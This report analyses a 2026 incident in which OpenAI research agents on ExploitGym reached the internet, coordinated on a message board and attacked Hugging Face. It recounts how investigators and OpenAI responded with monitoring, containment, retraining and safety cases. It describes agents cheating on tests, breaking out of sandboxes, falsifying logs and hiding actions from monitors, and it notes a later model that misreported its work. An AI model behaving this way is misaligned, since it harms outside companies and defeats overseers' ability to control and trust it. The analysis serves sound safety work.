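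OpenAI's report also shows that the trouble began well before July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and rebuild it |
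| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents start exchanging messages again |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents |

### What the investigators could read

METR and Redwood worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' actions and their unedited written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. OpenAI had more records, including those of the model's training runs.

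| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack | Messages and transcripts |
| Agents with impossible tasks were especially likely to join the message board | Test results and messages |
| Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task | Written reasoning |
| Some agents faked parts of the record of their own actions | Transcripts |
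| Cheating and unauthorised probing became more common during training | Written reasoning and actions from training runs |

An outsider with the same records could have reached all of these findings without access to the model's internals.

Logs are usually the most dependable form of transparency about an agent's use, but METR found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent under investigation had falsified the log. These were small, obvious experiments, and better fakes would have been harder to spot.

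There was also too much for people to read in full. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and if they averaged two million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to finish them. METR and Redwood therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but is not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

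### What the agents were after

An agent's motive here means the goal that its written reasoning gives for its actions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI likewise reported in August that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded instead that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

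METR had an AI agent label the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
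| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling agent had to choose one main motive for each agent, it judged that about 60% wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or records. METR had no time to check the labels carefully, and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate. The investigations agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but leave some doubt about what they hoped to find at Hugging Face.

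The agents were interested in the scorer because they mistakenly assumed it would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by a forbidden route. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents already had answers that would have passed. They attacked another company largely to get around a check that did not exist. The agents' written reasoning was very useful here because a list of the systems they entered would not have shown this mistake.

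It is weaker evidence about why the agents cooperated. Some wrote that they wanted to help their "peers". But an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been following a habit that earned rewards rather than acting on a wish to help. Someone able to run the model could test this by giving it the same task with the messages removed or reworded.

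The reasoning also shows that the agents broke rules they knew. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried. These agents might still do well on a moral test where they only had to judge whether such an attack is permissible.

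### Detecting and containing the failure

Dealing with a failure like this means detecting it, containing it, diagnosing the cause, correcting it, and confirming that the correction worked. Opacity makes some of these steps much harder than others.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert worked, and the responders traced it to the right test, but the on-call staff let the test continue. The leaders responsible for incident response also did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents. The network's opacity was not the main reason for these failures, since people who understood every weight could have made the same mistakes.

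Opacity matters more for failures that nobody has seen yet. Developers cannot inspect a network and list its tendencies, so they have to guess what to monitor. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of written reasoning on internal coding work and paid less attention to research tests like ExploitGym.

OpenAI has since expanded this monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Such a classifier only has to learn which patterns accompany misbehaviour, so it can use the model's internals without explaining them. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

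OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An hour is a long time for such fast agents, as about 100 of them joined the July attack in its busiest hour. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what to look for.

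A developer can contain a failure without explaining it. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it, except for one version that it missed until 29 July. Opacity made the shutdown broader than it might have been. An engineer who finds a faulty function in ordinary software can often disable it and leave the rest running. But nobody could identify the part of the network that had produced the attack, so OpenAI had to withdraw whole models.

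Locking the model away was a sensible precaution, but it also made diagnosis harder, because METR could not run the experiments that could have shown whether the model had a habit of cooperating or was responding to particular messages. A company could keep one copy for outside investigators in a much more restricted environment, although it would then have to rely on that environment to contain the model.

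### Looking for the cause

OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and tests. In its report, it blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

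The training records suggest that the behaviour came from training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it was not supposed to see. It obtained the original, submitted a copy and earned the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task both increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common, but serious cases rose sharply.

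This is good evidence about the conditions in which the agents misbehaved, but weaker evidence about the cause, because other things also change during a training run. As a model grows more capable, it will find more ways to cheat, whether or not earlier cheating was rewarded. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without the rewarded cheats and check whether the behaviour still appeared, but this would be very expensive for a large run.

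METR and Redwood could not check the diagnosis because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour, although METR had wanted investigators to ask it. The Decoder reports that METR's list of questions for such investigations includes whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

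OpenAI's findings are still a partial causal explanation in Vaassen's sense. People can act on the knowledge that impossible tasks and long working times make an attack more likely.

### Correcting it, and confirming the correction

OpenAI had tried one repair before the attack. On 5 and 6 July, its engineers found the software flaw that the agents had used, blocked it and rebuilt the service. Two days later, other agents had found another way to reach the internet. The repair had not removed the agents' tendency to look for such flaws.

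OpenAI can remove the impossible tasks from its tests. This should make the tests safer, but customers will still set impossible tasks, often without realising it. OpenAI can also change the instructions and software around the agent. In preliminary experiments, the ones it uses in its products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. Finally, it can retrain its models. It plans to penalise misaligned behaviour more widely during training, and to train models to resist messages from agents with unverified identities.

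After retraining, an opaque model may behave better without anyone knowing what it has learned. It might have learned to stop when a task is impossible, or to leave other companies' systems alone only when the task looks like ExploitGym.

Opacity probably does the most harm when we try to confirm that a correction has worked. Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents in July (METR says only "tens of thousands"), so that the 1,200 on the message board were 4% of them. If a correction made this behaviour 100 times rarer, 12 agents would still do it. Even that few could matter, because a single agent set up the main message board in July. Of the 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Because the failures were not independent, testing agents one at a time could badly underestimate the risk, so the tests also have to include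 large groups of agents that can influence one another.

Developers can also replay old failures to test new safeguards. After an earlier problem with a model for long tasks, OpenAI reran the model with new safeguards in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. A replay is a good way to check that safeguards will stop a known failure if it recurs in the same form. But the July agents changed their route after the first repair, and a replay of June's events would not have included the new route.

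### Fixes that work for unknown reasons

Developers who cannot find the cause of a failure can still search for training that removes it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) automated this search in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme. They had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception. To succeed, the AI systems had to improve a model's results on several public safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general abilities.

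A fix that improves only the scores it was designed to improve is worth little. Suppose a customer service agent makes false claims in 12% of the cases on one benchmark and 10% on another. Developers train it using only the first benchmark, and its rate of false claims there falls to 1%. If its rate on the second falls to 2%, the agent has probably learned something general about honesty. If that rate falls only to 9%, the agent has mostly learned how to do well on the first benchmark.

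Chen and colleagues included such a check. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of the search, in audits lasting several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the automated researchers had worked on. Starting from human researchers' ideas did not improve the results. Chen and colleagues judged success only by behaviour, so a method can qualify without anyone knowing what caused the failure or why the training removed it.

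The study therefore supports the claim that developers can repair some failures without understanding them, much as doctors used aspirin before they knew how it worked. However, the evidence that the repairs worked comes from further tests, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently elsewhere. The method also requires a failure that researchers can already measure. In early July, OpenAI had no benchmark for hundreds of agents recruiting one another to attack another company. After the attack, it created a test of the tendency to compromise infrastructure, so the method could help prevent a second incident but was not available for the first.

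Without an explanation, developers don't know where the repair stops working, as with the care home's program B. Even a partial explanation helps a lot. If OpenAI is right about impossible tasks, long working times and messages from other agents, it can test a retrained model under all 2³ = 8 combinations of these conditions being present or absent. If the model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs under seven combinations and 6% under the eighth, the developers know where the repair failed. Without any idea of the cause, they would not have known which conditions to vary.

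### Pauses and a cancelled release

Several of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 did not depend on a full explanation. The company said on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had used the time to strengthen and attack its research environments and expand monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied models' behaviour in smaller runs.

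In September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Teams of agents then tried to break out of the company's restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access during training and resumed training on 1 October.

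A pause stops new harm while people work on the other steps, but it doesn't repair anything by itself. Much of the work OpenAI describes went into containment and monitoring, which developers can improve while the cause is still uncertain. The September incident shows that the changes OpenAI had made by August were not enough.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September for a different reason. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

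OpenAI had good reason to withhold the model even without knowing why it had become worse. If the tests exaggerated the model's faults, the company lost some time and revenue, whereas releasing it would have exposed users to those faults if the tests were right. Poor results can therefore justify stopping a release even when good results from the same tests would not justify going ahead.

The missing explanation matters because OpenAI hopes to apply more reinforcement learning to the same base model and use it for later versions of GPT-6. If the dishonesty came from the last stage of training, redoing that stage may avoid it. If it came from the base model, the next version could inherit it, perhaps in a form that the same tests do not detect.

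### Safety cases

After a pause, someone has to decide whether it is safe to continue. A safety case sets out the reasons for thinking so, so that others can challenge them. Waymo relies on one before it uses new software. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. A developer can also write a safety case for training, before any customer uses the model.

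Suppose a company wants to train its customer service agent to manage customer records.

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | This training run will not destroy any real customer records |
| Argument | The agent works on invented records and cannot reach the real ones; if it somehow does, the company can restore them from a copy |
| Evidence | A map of every connection to the training computers, the results of a month of attempted break-outs, and a successful restoration last week |

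The case makes no assumption about the agent's goals. Its weak point is that the two protections might fail together. If the agent gets past the barrier in 1 run in 100 and restoration fails 1 time in 50, the company loses records in 1 run in 5,000, as long as the failures are independent. If an agent that gets past the barrier can always reach the copy too, the company may lose records in as many as 1 run in 100. OpenAI's technical report reaches the same conclusion from the July incident and calls for several independent controls.

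A safety case should also list what would invalidate it. A case for running ExploitGym would presumably have relied on the claim that the agents could not reach the internet, which events in late May had already contradicted. If the staff who saw that evidence had known that a written case depended on the claim, somebody would have been obliged to stop the tests or find a better argument before the attack in July.

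In September, OpenAI published its ideas on how to make a safety case for training new models. Zvi was not sure they would be enough, but thought full implementation would be a huge improvement. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among its new processes. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

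### Claims that need evidence about the model

OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxes (restricted computing environments) and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment and the controls around the model become more important as it gains access to more systems, because users give a deployed agent access to their files, accounts and tools, and blocking all of that access would make the agent useless.

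| Claim in a safety case | What can support it | What people must know about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in training cannot reach the internet | Barriers and attempted break-outs | How good it is at breaking out |
| Staff will stop a serious violation within an hour | Monitoring and practice alerts | Whether its reasoning and actions reveal violations |
| The agent will not use a customer's account for things she did not request | Permission checks for the riskiest actions | How it behaves when it has access and nobody has forbidden the action |
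| The agent will tell the customer honestly what it did | Comparison with the logs | Whether it stays honest when the logs are incomplete |
| The agent will behave in use as it did in tests | Monitoring after release | Whether signs of a test affect its behaviour |

The first two claims can rest mainly on containment and monitoring, but even they require some knowledge of the model. A barrier that contains one generation of agents may not contain the next. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its barriers continually, and any break-out proves that a barrier has a hole. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the barrier is secure, since the testing models might be less capable than the one in training or might not try their hardest. Monitoring also depends on the model, because some models are harder to monitor than others.

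The other three claims are mainly about the model. Both faults Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra fall under them, and stronger barriers during training would not have fixed either. Evidence for these claims has to come from realistic tests, supervised use and whatever people can learn from the model's reasoning and internals. That evidence currently provides less assurance than a good barrier does, so a careful developer would limit what a released agent can do until it has a record of behaving well.

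Someone also has to check the evidence. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, so a safety case that cited those monitors would still depend partly on OpenAI's word.
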